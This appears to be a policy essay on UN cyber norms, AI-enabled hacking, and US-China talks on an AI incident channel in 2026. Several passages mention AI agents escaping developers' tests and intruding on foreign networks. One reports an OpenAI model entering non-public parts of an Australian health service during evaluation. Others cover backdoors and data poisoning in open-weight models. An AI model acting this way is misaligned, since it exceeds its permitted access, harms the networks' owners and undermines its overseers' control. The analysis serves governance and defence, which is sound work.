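Norm C depends on what a state knows. Under the 2021 guidance, a state that learns of a wrongful act on its territory should take reasonable steps within its capacity to end it, but it need not monitor all traffic. With AI, more than one government may be able to help, because an agent might run on a rented server in one country and send its requests to a model hosted in another. When Chinese spies used Claude Code against targets around the world in 2025, the company that could see the pattern was American. But a government doesn't automatically learn what its companies know, so the norm would be more effective if governments required AI companies to report such findings. No AI company will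 see the activity, however, if the attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

This norm matters a lot to small states. Vanuatu called it one of the most consequential parts of the framework for countries targeted by cyber operations, and asked for more discussion of what it requires of a state with few technicians. Ukraine applied it to ransomware groups that operate from Russia. Strictly speaking, an internationally wrongful act is one for which a state is responsible, so norm H fits independent criminals better. As worded in Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*, norm H covers "malicious ICT activity" against another state's critical infrastructure, whoever is behind it.

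Norm F protects services that the public depends on, and each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. Vanuatu asked other states to affirm that the norm covers its disaster warning and relief systems, which serve 83 islands. However, the norm covers only damage that a state intends, and only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". A government that considers an operation lawful can therefore say it has kept the norm, even if other states disagree about the law.

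Norm I is the closest thing the UN has to a rule on data poisoning. A backdoor in a model is a harmful hidden function, so an intelligence agency that planted one in a widely used open-weight model would be acting against the norm. The safeguards that governments already recommend, such as signed files and bills of materials, are the kind of reasonable steps the norm mentions. What counts as a malicious tool is less clear, and states face the same difficulty with export controls and the Pall Mall code.

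Governments also cite the norm for opposite purposes. Italy listed its trusted procurement rules as a way of implementing it. China also wants common rules on supply chains, but it wants states to oppose splitting them up for political reasons. It sees many Western restrictions on its companies as doing exactly that.

Norm J has become more important now that AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. But states need only "encourage" responsible reporting, and the norm does not clearly oblige an intelligence agency to report a flaw it wants to use. The United States has an internal process for deciding which flaws to disclose. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days, and critics fear that China's hackers also see the reports. If governments can find thousands of flaws with a restricted model, their decisions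 about disclosure affect many more users than in 2015. The norm's reference to remedies also fits AI models poorly, because many of their weaknesses have no complete fix.

### A hospital attacked through a third country

Suppose States A and B are not at war. An intelligence agency in State A rents servers in State C and runs an AI agent on them. On the agency's orders, the agent gets into a hospital network in State B through an unpatched flaw, scrambles the patient records and shuts down the admissions system, so ambulances have to take patients elsewhere.

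State A has acted against norm F, even though an AI agent did the work, because the agency chose the target and launched the operation. State B should have protected the hospital under norm G, but its failure doesn't excuse State A. State B should also examine the evidence before responding, under norm B, since the traffic seems to come from State C. The 2021 guidance states that the use of a country's infrastructure does not in itself make that country responsible.

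B then notifies C. Officials can find each other through a directory of contact points that the last working group set up. C should acknowledge the message, get the hosting company to disconnect the servers, and preserve the logs. If C knowingly does nothing, it goes against norms (c) and (h). The agent makes this harder mainly because it is fast, and could move to servers in a fourth country before anyone in C's ministry has read the message. It would help if C let hosting companies act on a credible warning at night without waiting for an official.

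Other states should help too if B asks. Tonga told the July session that ransomware had encrypted its national health information system the year before, and thanked partners for their help, which it said was in the spirit of the norms.

The UN's cyber norms are voluntary. International law is binding, but governments disagree on how it applies in cyberspace. According to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), only 37 states had published their own positions as of October 2026. Many more have expressed a view collectively, through the common positions adopted by the African Union and the EU.

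#### What binding law adds

B's most obvious objection is that A violated its sovereignty. The African Union's common position treats any unauthorised access by one state to computers in another as unlawful. On that view, A broke the law as soon as the agent entered the network, and would have done so even if the agent had only looked around. Britain accepts that sovereignty is a principle of international law but denies that it is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. If B shared Britain's view, it would need another argument.

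B could invoke the rule against intervention, which nearly all states accept. The rule prohibits coercion in matters that a state is free to decide for itself. The EU told the July session that ransomware can violate it. If A attacked the hospital to force B to change its foreign policy, B would have a strong case. If A was only testing the agent, B would have to argue that depriving a government of control over its health service is coercive in itself. Britain's attorney general made roughly that argument in 2022, giving the disruption of essential medical care as an example.

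In an armed conflict, the laws of war would also apply. States disagree on whether disabling a system without physically damaging it is an "attack", and on whether the law protects data. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published a study of these differences in July 2026. France counts an operation as an attack if the system no longer provides its service, while Israel requires physical damage. The law is clearer for hospitals than for banks, because the parties to a conflict must respect and protect medical facilities even from interference that falls short of an attack.

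The law is also unsettled for State C. Japan told the session that states have a binding duty of due diligence, meaning they must take reasonable steps to prevent others from using their territory to cause harm. Britain and the United States have not accepted that such a duty applies specifically to cyberspace. So if C ignored B's message, it would be breaking the law in Japan's view but only departing from a voluntary norm in Britain's.

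State A cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the AI agent, because states are responsible for what their own agencies do and for what private hackers do on their instructions or under their direction or control. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, finds that debates about AI have paid relatively little attention to the law of state responsibility and have focused on autonomous weapons. This law probably works well enough in the hospital case, provided B can prove who ran the agent and that the agent followed its instructions.

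### Gaps, and how to fill them

Some doubt that technology-neutral wording is enough. EU Cyber Direct writes that AI brings "forms of autonomy that strain norms written for human-directed conduct".

One gap concerns what counts as critical infrastructure. At the July session, several delegations mentioned data centres among the facilities whose disruption would be a strategic risk, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. A state can already declare its data centres critical. Even if it doesn't, an operation that cuts off a hospital's records by shutting down a data centre has impaired a critical service. It would still help if states publicly declared which data centres are critical, so that no attacker could claim not to have known. They would have to be selective, though, because a government that calls every data centre critical, including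 those that serve its armed forces, will not persuade a rival to spare them all.

Weights and training data are harder to bring under the norms. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so norm F, which covers damage and impairment, does not apply to the theft, and none of the 11 norms plainly forbids spying. China proposed in July that states should not steal key data from each other's critical infrastructure. That would cover weights if a state classed its AI laboratories as critical, but many intelligence services collect such data and would probably not stop. Training data is often spread over millions of public web pages, which no state can sensibly claim as its infrastructure. Norm I is a better starting point for training data, because states could agree that secretly poisoning data the public relies on counts as a harmful hidden function.

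Norm F's reference to intent leaves another gap, because a state that released a self-spreading agent could say it hadn't singled out any hospital the agent reached. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, a program that copied itself between computers, disrupted hospitals in Britain, although nobody seems to have singled them out. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* warns that operators who use AI-written code without reviewing it may not know how it will behave, how long it will persist or who else might exploit it. The laws of war prohibit indiscriminate attacks, but only in armed conflict.

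A norm against this could require states to limit where an agent can spread, set a date on which it stops working, and keep a tested way to shut it down. The norm would not have to mention AI, because a rule that states should be able to stop any operation they start would cover worms as well as agents. It would also fit the 11 existing norms, which concern conduct too. The drawback is that defenders who find a reliable off switch can use it to stop the operation, as a researcher did with WannaCry.

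#### A duty of human control

States could borrow a principle from the talks on autonomous weapons. According to the same article, the UN's expert group on the subject agreed that people must keep control over the use of such weapons. The participants remain divided over whether to also ban some of them.

For cyber operations, the difficulty is deciding what a person must approve. An agent may try thousands of commands in an hour, and an officer who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. If the officer approved only the general aim, the agent might break into a hospital's network as the easiest route to its target. A workable duty would probably require a person to approve each network the agent may enter and each destructive step, such as erasing data, and let the agent choose its methods within those limits.

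Military officials have long argued that even defence has to move at the speed of cyberspace. That is a good reason to let software block traffic or isolate a machine on the defender's own network, but a much weaker reason to let it strike back automatically at someone else's computers. In the hospital example, an automatic counterattack by B would hit servers in C, which may belong to an innocent company. A duty limited to operations on other people's networks would not affect most defenders.

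Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a state had met such a duty. Nobody at the hospital could tell from the damage whether an officer in State A had approved the operation. States could at least publish their rules for authorising these operations, so that their own courts and parliaments could hold them to those rules.

### From cyber operations to other military AI

Armies also use AI to choose targets, fly drones and plan operations, and the cyber norms don't cover most of these uses. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study published in September, examines what future talks on military AI can learn from ICT security, including on areas of convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building.

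Diplomats working on military AI start from some of the same principles as the UN's cyber norms. HCSS's *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025) found no significant opposition to applying existing law, although AI makes it harder to determine which state is responsible for a violation. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* reports that the Blueprint for Action, a set of principles from 2024, also affirms that military AI must comply with international law.

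But these talks are at a much earlier stage. The UN held its first informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, and GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) predicts that great powers' reluctance will make progress difficult. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of 80 states signed a list of recommendations at a separate conference in Spain. The UN took 17 years to get from Russia's first resolution to the list of 11 cyber norms, and military AI is changing too fast for states to wait that long.

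Some parts of the cyber framework would be easier to borrow than others. A directory of contact points could help an officer find out whether a foreign drone that crossed a border was malfunctioning. The advice to consider all the evidence before responding also carries over. Norm C is less useful, since few armed drones reach their targets through a third country's servers without that country's knowledge.

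### Who wants new rules?

Western states mostly want to apply the existing norms. The EU published an account of how its laws and agencies implement each norm and invited other states to do the same, while Canada has published a survey of its own practice. Portugal argued that states had deliberately designed the forum to focus more on implementation than on further norms or binding instruments. If negotiations on new rules begin, other states may also want to weaken the existing ones, a risk that these Western governments seldom spell out in public.

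Russia has wanted a binding treaty for many years, and in 2023 it and a few partners circulated a concept for one. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) reports an official view of the July session, apparently Moscow's, that the greatest danger is the use of ICT to undermine states' sovereignty and territorial integrity and to interfere in their internal affairs. Western governments suspect that a treaty built on these concerns would justify censorship. The UN can still produce treaties in this field, since in 2024 the General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime, also a Russian initiative. But that convention is mainly about prosecuting criminals, and governments find it harder to accept limits on their own intelligence services.

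In July, Cuba made the fullest case for a treaty. It argued that voluntary norms depend on political will and that attacks have grown faster and more sophisticated every year despite them. It proposed an instrument with binding obligations and permanent monitoring. Ukraine replied that the UN Charter is also legally binding and has not stopped Russia from breaching it. This is a good argument against the idea that legal form alone changes behaviour, but it doesn't address Cuba's point about monitoring, which the voluntary norms lack.

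China asked for new norms and put AI first, proposing that states guard against the security and geopolitical risks of combining frontier models with cyber technology. Its other proposals concerned data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains. It did not say in the session what limits on frontier models it had in mind, or whether they would apply to its own open-weight models.

Developing states disagree about whether to add new norms. Brazil saw no conflict between implementing old norms and adopting new ones, as long as everyone agrees. Morocco did not want the list "set in stone", given how quickly AI is changing. Thailand was open to additions but warned against rules that shut poorer countries out of technology. The Pacific island states wanted the existing norms fully implemented first. Tonga complained that drafting takes time away from helping states carry out their existing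 commitments. Botswana considered the lack of technicians and institutions more pressing than the whole debate, and a norm on supervising AI agents would mean little to a country that cannot yet detect an intrusion.

One possible compromise is to add advice on AI to a draft checklist of practical steps for each norm, which the last working group left unfinished. Many delegations in the UN's July transcript wanted to complete it. The advice could include limiting the permissions of AI agents in hospitals, and adding it would not change the norms themselves. But Iran wants work on the checklist to proceed alongside a structured process for drafting new norms. Because the forum works by consensus, Iran could hold up the checklist to get that process.

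#### What July settled, and what comes in December

Delegations at the July session broadly agreed on the threat. According to UNIDIR's summary, they described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for flaws, speeds up operations and helps attackers with few resources. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned of indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation. Some delegations did not want to repeat work on AI that other UN bodies are already doing. The forum's chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, is well placed to prevent such duplication because she also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

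The session adopted no norm on AI. The subject now passes to the thematic groups, which are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. Australia and Egypt will lead the group on emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure, a topic broad enough to include AI. Malaysia and the Netherlands will lead the group on the basic capacities that states need to protect infrastructure and implement the framework.

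China has asked the first group to consider its proposals, and the African Union Commission wants the group to prioritize AI. South Africa would start with norms F, G and H, which together cover most of the hospital example. The groups can only make recommendations, so every state at the 2027 plenary would have to consent to any common interpretation of the norms.

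## The case for limited cooperation between rivals: the United States and China

The UN's forum on cyber norms works by consensus among nearly 200 states, but companies in two countries develop almost all of the strongest AI models. Supporters of limited cooperation argue that the United States and China could do a lot of good by agreeing on a few matters where both stand to lose. If a ransomware gang uses a Chinese model to attack a hospital in Ohio, or an American one to attack a bank in Chengdu, neither government gains. Both could also suffer if an AI agent escaped a developer's test and broke into foreign networks, especially if the victims mistook it for a deliberate attack.

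The United States and China could cooperate in limited ways on AI security without trusting each other on Taiwan, trade or spying. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

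### Four views from an unofficial dialogue

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese experts for unofficial talks on AI and national security. Two participants from each country set out their views in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

Kyle Chan, an American, proposes three forms of cooperation. The two countries could agree on what deployed models should refuse to do in hacking, chemistry and biology, so that criminals can't switch to the more permissive country's models. They could also exchange information about people who have tried to misuse models, including sample prompts and patterns of behaviour. Finally, they could set up emergency channels. Officials would need to talk before anyone retaliates if, for example, a group attacked one country and made the attack seem to come from the other.

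Michael O'Hanlon, also American, supports these ideas but doubts they will be enough. Arms control works best when inspectors have something large to look at, such as a missile silo, and computers and biology laboratories do not stand out in this way. States have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He thinks efforts to prevent misuse will probably succeed only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other, and he urges China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence. That would be much harder than setting up a hotline, and supporters of limited cooperation would prefer not to wait for it.

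On the Chinese side, Qi Haotian broadly agrees with Chan but attaches conditions. Qi thinks cooperation should address specific dangers, such as AI-enabled intrusions into hospitals or banks, and leave political values aside. It should begin with small steps, such as each country adopting similar safeguards in parallel. It should also avoid broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, because these could hold back development in poorer countries.

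Zheng Lefeng, the other Chinese author, thinks the two countries can start the work but can't finish it alone, because attackers would move to whichever country has the weakest rules. The nuclear non-proliferation system relied on controlling scarce materials, and AI has no equivalent as hard to get as enriched uranium. Zheng wants the two governments to agree on "red lines" for the most catastrophic uses and then take them to the UN.

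All four authors favour cooperation against misuse, but they would probably disagree about open-weight models. Users can train the safeguards out of such a model, so Chan's common restrictions would hold everywhere only if developers withheld the weights of some models. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and Qi would probably see withholding them as the kind of broad limit he opposes.

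This argument also depends on a distinction between state and non-state attackers that is not always clear. According to Anthropic, the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 worked for the Chinese state, so Beijing would have had little interest in helping to stop them. Governments sometimes tolerate criminals who attack only foreigners. The two governments most plausibly share an interest in stopping groups that threaten both countries and in preventing accidents.

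### Which technical work can rivals share?

Locks on nuclear weapons made them safer without making them more powerful. AI safety research is often harder to separate from capabilities research, so Bucknall and colleagues examine four risks before recommending that rivals work together. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, including at dangerous tasks, or help the rival more than one's own country. It might also expose secrets, such as weak points in a power grid, or let the rival compromise one's systems, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

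They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on evaluations or shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters. These categories are broad, and the conclusion can change depending on exactly what a government shares.

A written test procedure is fairly safe to share. The two countries could agree, for instance, to give every attack on an agent 25 tries and to count it as a success only if the agent carries out the planted instruction. That would not make any model more capable or reveal anything about either country's networks. Sharing is riskier when the method includes techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which improved results so much that some developers built it into their products. A good test of hacking ability also gives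 a developer something to train towards. The two governments could therefore share the procedure and keep the techniques and hacking tasks private.

Sharing a working attack fails the test while the weakness remains open, because the rival could use the attack directly. It may also work on more models than the sender expects, since attacks often transfer between models. The danger falls once developers fix the weakness, though old copies of open-weight models stay in use. The choice is harder when an American agency finds an attack that works only on Chinese models. Reporting it would protect Chinese hospitals that use those models, and perhaps hospitals elsewhere, but the agency would lose a means of spying.

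Chan wants the two sides to exchange lists of threat actors. Such a list would not speed up anyone's research, but it could expose secrets by showing what a company can detect. If an American list included hackers who secretly work for Beijing, Chinese intelligence would learn which of its operations had failed. Either government could also add dissidents to its list and ask the other country's companies to close their accounts. It would be safer to begin with descriptions of criminal methods and the addresses of servers used in attacks, and to leave out names until each side has seen how the other uses the information.

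Protocols for verifying claims about AI models are the safest work for rivals to share. If a developer states that it trained a model on a particular dataset, or with no more than a certain amount of computing power, a protocol would let outsiders check that claim without seeing the rest of the developer's work. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Some risk remains, because an inspector in a data centre could take note of its security systems, and a partner who helps to design the protocol could hide a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. But many of the methods are still immature, and they are among the least ready to use of the work that rivals might share.

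### What the two governments agreed in September

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them. Shortly before the talks resumed, Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that they had lapsed for more than two years.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). That omission probably made the proposal easier for Beijing to consider.

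Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and late on 25 September the White House announced that they would set up a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the American fact sheet. China published its own summary, which differs in some details. Officials and state media later said what each side hoped to discuss in November.

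| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Hopes for November | Tests before release, human authority over important decisions, prompt warnings of serious incidents | A common scale of risks, rules on what to report and how fast, a voice for more countries |

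The White House says that both leaders chose the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "artificial intelligence". The difference may only reflect Trump's preferred wording, since his administration uses the new term for AI in general. But it could cause trouble if an incident involved an ordinary model and one side argued that the channel was only for the most advanced systems.

The Chinese hopes in the table come from *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster. It gives more detail on the channel than the American fact sheet. According to the article, the two sides should settle which incidents they must report, how soon, what information to include, and what happens if one side fails to report. A source close to the Chinese negotiators said the September talks were too short to cover these details. The article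 isn't an official negotiating position, but it shows that someone in Beijing has thought about how the channel would work in practice.

The two governments disagree more about the role of other countries. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed further talks with Washington but said the UN should be at the centre of AI governance, Xinhua reported. Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in November that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). For now, Zheng's hope of taking bilateral agreements to the UN seems unlikely to be realised.

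Trade negotiators are running the talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the September exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. An analysis from Fudan University, written before the May summit, gave a practical reason for using the trade teams, which meet often and have a stable channel. It also expected the talks to lean towards trade issues such as export controls. Under this arrangement, a quarrel over tariffs could lead either side to cancel a meeting about runaway agents.

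### Did the November round take place?

On 10 November, Bessent described the plans to an audience in New York. The United States and China would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents. He accepted that their interests "will not always coincide", and the plans included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

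This agenda begins with testing practices, which are one of the harder subjects by Bucknall and colleagues' standard because they can include sensitive techniques. A shared definition of an AI incident is easier to agree on because it is a protocol, and the channel can't work properly without one.

A week after the speech, the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should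 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

If both sides stand by it, this goes further than the November 2024 understanding, in which Xi and President Biden agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a spoken summary on television leaves a lot undefined. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each target, or that someone switched the system on that morning.

There is no public sign that the dialogue held a separate session in November. On 24 November Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described it as due that month. Officials may well have discussed AI around the Shenzhen meeting, since Bessent was there. The two governments seem to have reached an understanding on military AI that month, but it is known only from Bessent's account. Neither appears to have published a definition of a reportable incident or announced that the channel is working.

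### What a working channel needs

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took about half a day to reach Kennedy in readable form. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link for crises the following year. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

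An AI channel could serve the same purpose. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory at night and starts trying passwords at a power company in Guangdong. Chinese defenders see an intrusion from American servers, while the people who could explain that it was an accident are asleep in California.

The United States and China first need an agreed threshold for sending alerts. Christopher LaRoche argues, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries have no shared criteria for this and that one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Because the agreement covered incidents that "could create a risk",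 neither side had to wait for an explosion before notifying the other.

AI incidents are much more varied, and some do little damage. In June 2026, during a training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, a threshold based on damage would probably not have required an alert. It would suit the channel's purpose better to require an alert whenever the other side could mistake an incident for a state attack, which would have covered this case. That rule would also produce more alerts, so the governments might want a routine route for minor cases and an urgent one for an agent that is still active.

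Each government would also have to require its own developers to immediately report incidents above the threshold, or it would have nothing to pass on.

The channel needs staff who are on duty day and night and know whom to call. Since 1988 the United States and Russia have had nuclear risk reduction centres, which are staffed around the clock and handle notices under arms control agreements. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after telling Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. A warning about an AI agent could get lost in the same way between a trade ministry and the engineers who defend a power grid. In October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet. The ministry suggested asking the department in charge but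 did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn.

Each alert should cover a fixed list of items, so that the sender doesn't have to decide under pressure what to reveal. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. An AI alert could state when the agent escaped, which servers it is using, which networks it has reached, how defenders can recognise its traffic and what the developer is doing to stop it. The sender would not need to reveal the model's weights or the weakness that let the agent out.

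Both governments would also need to commit to answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. A duty to answer could be modest, such as confirming receipt within 30 minutes and giving a first technical reply within a few hours. Operators of the Washington–Moscow link test it every hour, so they know that it works and that somebody is there. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a related case for a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular drills with invented incidents would be a cheap way to build that habit, and would quickly show whether both sides understand the threshold in the same way.

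### Can a rival ignore the channel or lie through it?

Critics can point to the balloon incident as proof that China treats communication as a favour it can withdraw. A government that is angry, or still trying to find out what its own people have done, may not answer a call. Critics also doubt that Beijing would keep an agreement, because it is disputed whether it kept a 2015 one on commercial hacking. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators also distrust Washington, claiming that it wanted the talks because it fears losing the AI race and that it will tighten its controls on China anyway.

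Beijing might ignore messages sent through the channel, so the United States has reason not to depend on it, but that is a weak argument against having one. If Beijing doesn't answer an urgent and specific warning, the United States is roughly where it would have been without a channel, and it has learned something from the silence that it couldn't have learned without asking.

Lying is a more serious problem. A government could attack with an AI agent, then report that the agent had escaped from a test and gain time if the victim held back for a few hours. In Chan's example of a disguised attack, Beijing's denial would not help Washington much on its own, since a guilty government would deny it too.

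An alert that an attack is unintended has to include details the other side can check. If the sender names the servers the AI agent is using and describes its traffic, defenders can compare this with what they see on their own networks and block the traffic. A government that wanted its attack to succeed would be reluctant to hand over accurate details. It could still disclose some servers and hide others, so the receiving side should use the alert but keep defending itself as if the attack were deliberate. It can reasonably delay retaliation, which seldom needs to happen within hours.

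The two governments should also agree that reporting an accident does not excuse it. The reporting government would still have to help stop the agent and could still owe compensation. Otherwise, a government could release an agent deliberately and claim it had escaped. But if the penalties for an honest report are too harsh, governments and companies will keep quiet, so hiding an incident should carry heavier consequences than reporting one.

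Even accurate alerts reveal information to the other side. American officials would learn from China's questions how much Chinese defenders can see, and from a Chinese warning that a laboratory there has an agent capable of escaping. Fixing the content of these messages keeps such disclosures to a minimum. Starting with small incidents would also help, because neither side has much to hide about them. After a few dozen accurate reports, officials on both sides would have some basis for deciding whether to believe an urgent one, and a government planning to lie would have more to lose.

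## The case for relying on national strength rather than agreements

Some officials and scholars think no agreement on AI hacking can restrain a dishonest government, so they would rather rely on their own country's capabilities. A channel between Washington and Beijing has this weakness, though it does help an honest government explain an accident.

Inspectors cannot count hacking agents the way they count missile silos, because an agent is a file and a government may have one copy or a million. An inspector who found one might not be able to tell it from the software a company uses to test its own network. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which opposes such a race, concedes that AI "escapes easy counting" and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong.

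Governments also use hacking tools in secret and can deny it afterwards. They won't give up spying, and an agent that breaks into a ministry to copy files can often delete them too, so a ban on sabotage alone would be hard to check. On this view, a government that obeyed such a ban would give up a weapon that its rivals still had. It would be safer relying on good defences, the ability to strike back, and better AI than anyone else.

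Good defences and the ability to strike back both help deter attacks by making them less attractive. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an attack likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the attacker suffer even if the attack succeeds. Patched software and tested backups deter by denial, whoever the attacker is. Punishment requires the defender to know who attacked and the attacker to believe the threat. Making the threat believable is difficult when the weapon is a secret software flaw, because a government that reveals the flaw to prove its strength gives its rival a chance to fix it.

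A lead in AI could help a country with both cyber attack and defence. Within weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers had used up much of what they had prepared and turned to cruder methods, according to an analysis by Jon Bateman cited by Just Security. A country with capable AI agents could keep up an attack or a defence for much longer. But a lead is worth little if rivals can steal it. Experts in discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that many AI companies still protect their model weights about as well as a university or start-up would.

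### Why Deeks expects no treaty on the nuclear model

Deeks (2023), in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation*, argues that nuclear arms control is a poor guide to how states will regulate the AI they use for national security. Deeks, a law professor who had recently worked for the US National Security Council, expects states to follow the path they took on hostile cyber operations. Years of talks on cyber norms showed how hard it is for states to agree globally on what is acceptable, and she thinks a broad agreement on AI is very unlikely without an international crisis.

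Each state will mostly set rules for itself, and close allies will compare theirs. For example, the United States might decide how certain an AI system must be before it can select a foreign server as a target, and Britain might adopt a similar rule. If a rival used such a system recklessly, the allies would spy on the programme, disrupt it covertly, impose sanctions or prosecute the people involved, rather than take the rival to court under a treaty.

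This is a forecast, and it only partly supports relying on national strength, since allies who agree on rules are still cooperating. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is consistent with Deeks's argument, because it is not a treaty and sets no limits on what either side may build.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, also think that states are reluctant to sign binding agreements, but their answer is confidence-building measures. These need no vote in Congress, and a state can suspend them in protest. They point out that Russia kept sending the United States notices of missile launches after invading Ukraine, which shows that enemies sometimes keep voluntary arrangements. But satellites can detect missile launches, so Russia had little to gain by hiding one. A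 government could hide an AI operation much more easily.

### American policy in 2026

On 6 March 2026 the White House published a seven-page national cyber strategy. Defense One (2026) lists its six pillars as shaping adversaries' behaviour, sensible regulation, secure federal networks, secure critical infrastructure, superiority in new technologies, and a skilled workforce. In his introduction, President Trump wrote of using American cyber capabilities for "both offensive and defensive missions". Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program* quotes the strategy's promise to "unleash the private sector" by giving companies incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks.

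The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that every pillar of the strategy mirrors earlier government policy. The role of private companies changed more, but this shift became clear only in August.

Trump has been blunter about AI than about cyber operations. Rendall and colleagues quote his statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite a *New York Times* report from September in which he said that reining in AI required only a smart president. His administration wants to remove regulations that it thinks could make the United States lose its lead, and in November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules. Yet he accepts some controls and agreements. His government restricted Anthropic's models in June, and he agreed to the incident channel with Xi.

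In a separate memorandum, the president told security agencies to buy and use advanced AI models, according to Threat Beat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap*. US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations, wants the strongest models wherever they come from. Its chief AI officer told Sabin, in *Future of Cybersecurity*, that the command is building systems that can switch between models, in case operators want an open-source Chinese one. Being able to switch makes the command less dependent on any one company, but a model from a rival state could contain a hidden backdoor.

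### Companies that hack for the government

The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which Trump signed on 12 August, creates a programme in which American companies can hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf.

Suppose a gang keeps attacking a bank in Ohio. The bank can hire a company in the programme and share what it knows about the attacks. The company finds the gang's servers and proposes an operation to the National Coordination Center, the federal body that runs the programme. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, coordinate before they approve the operation in writing. The company can then break in and secretly watch the gang, or disrupt or destroy its systems.

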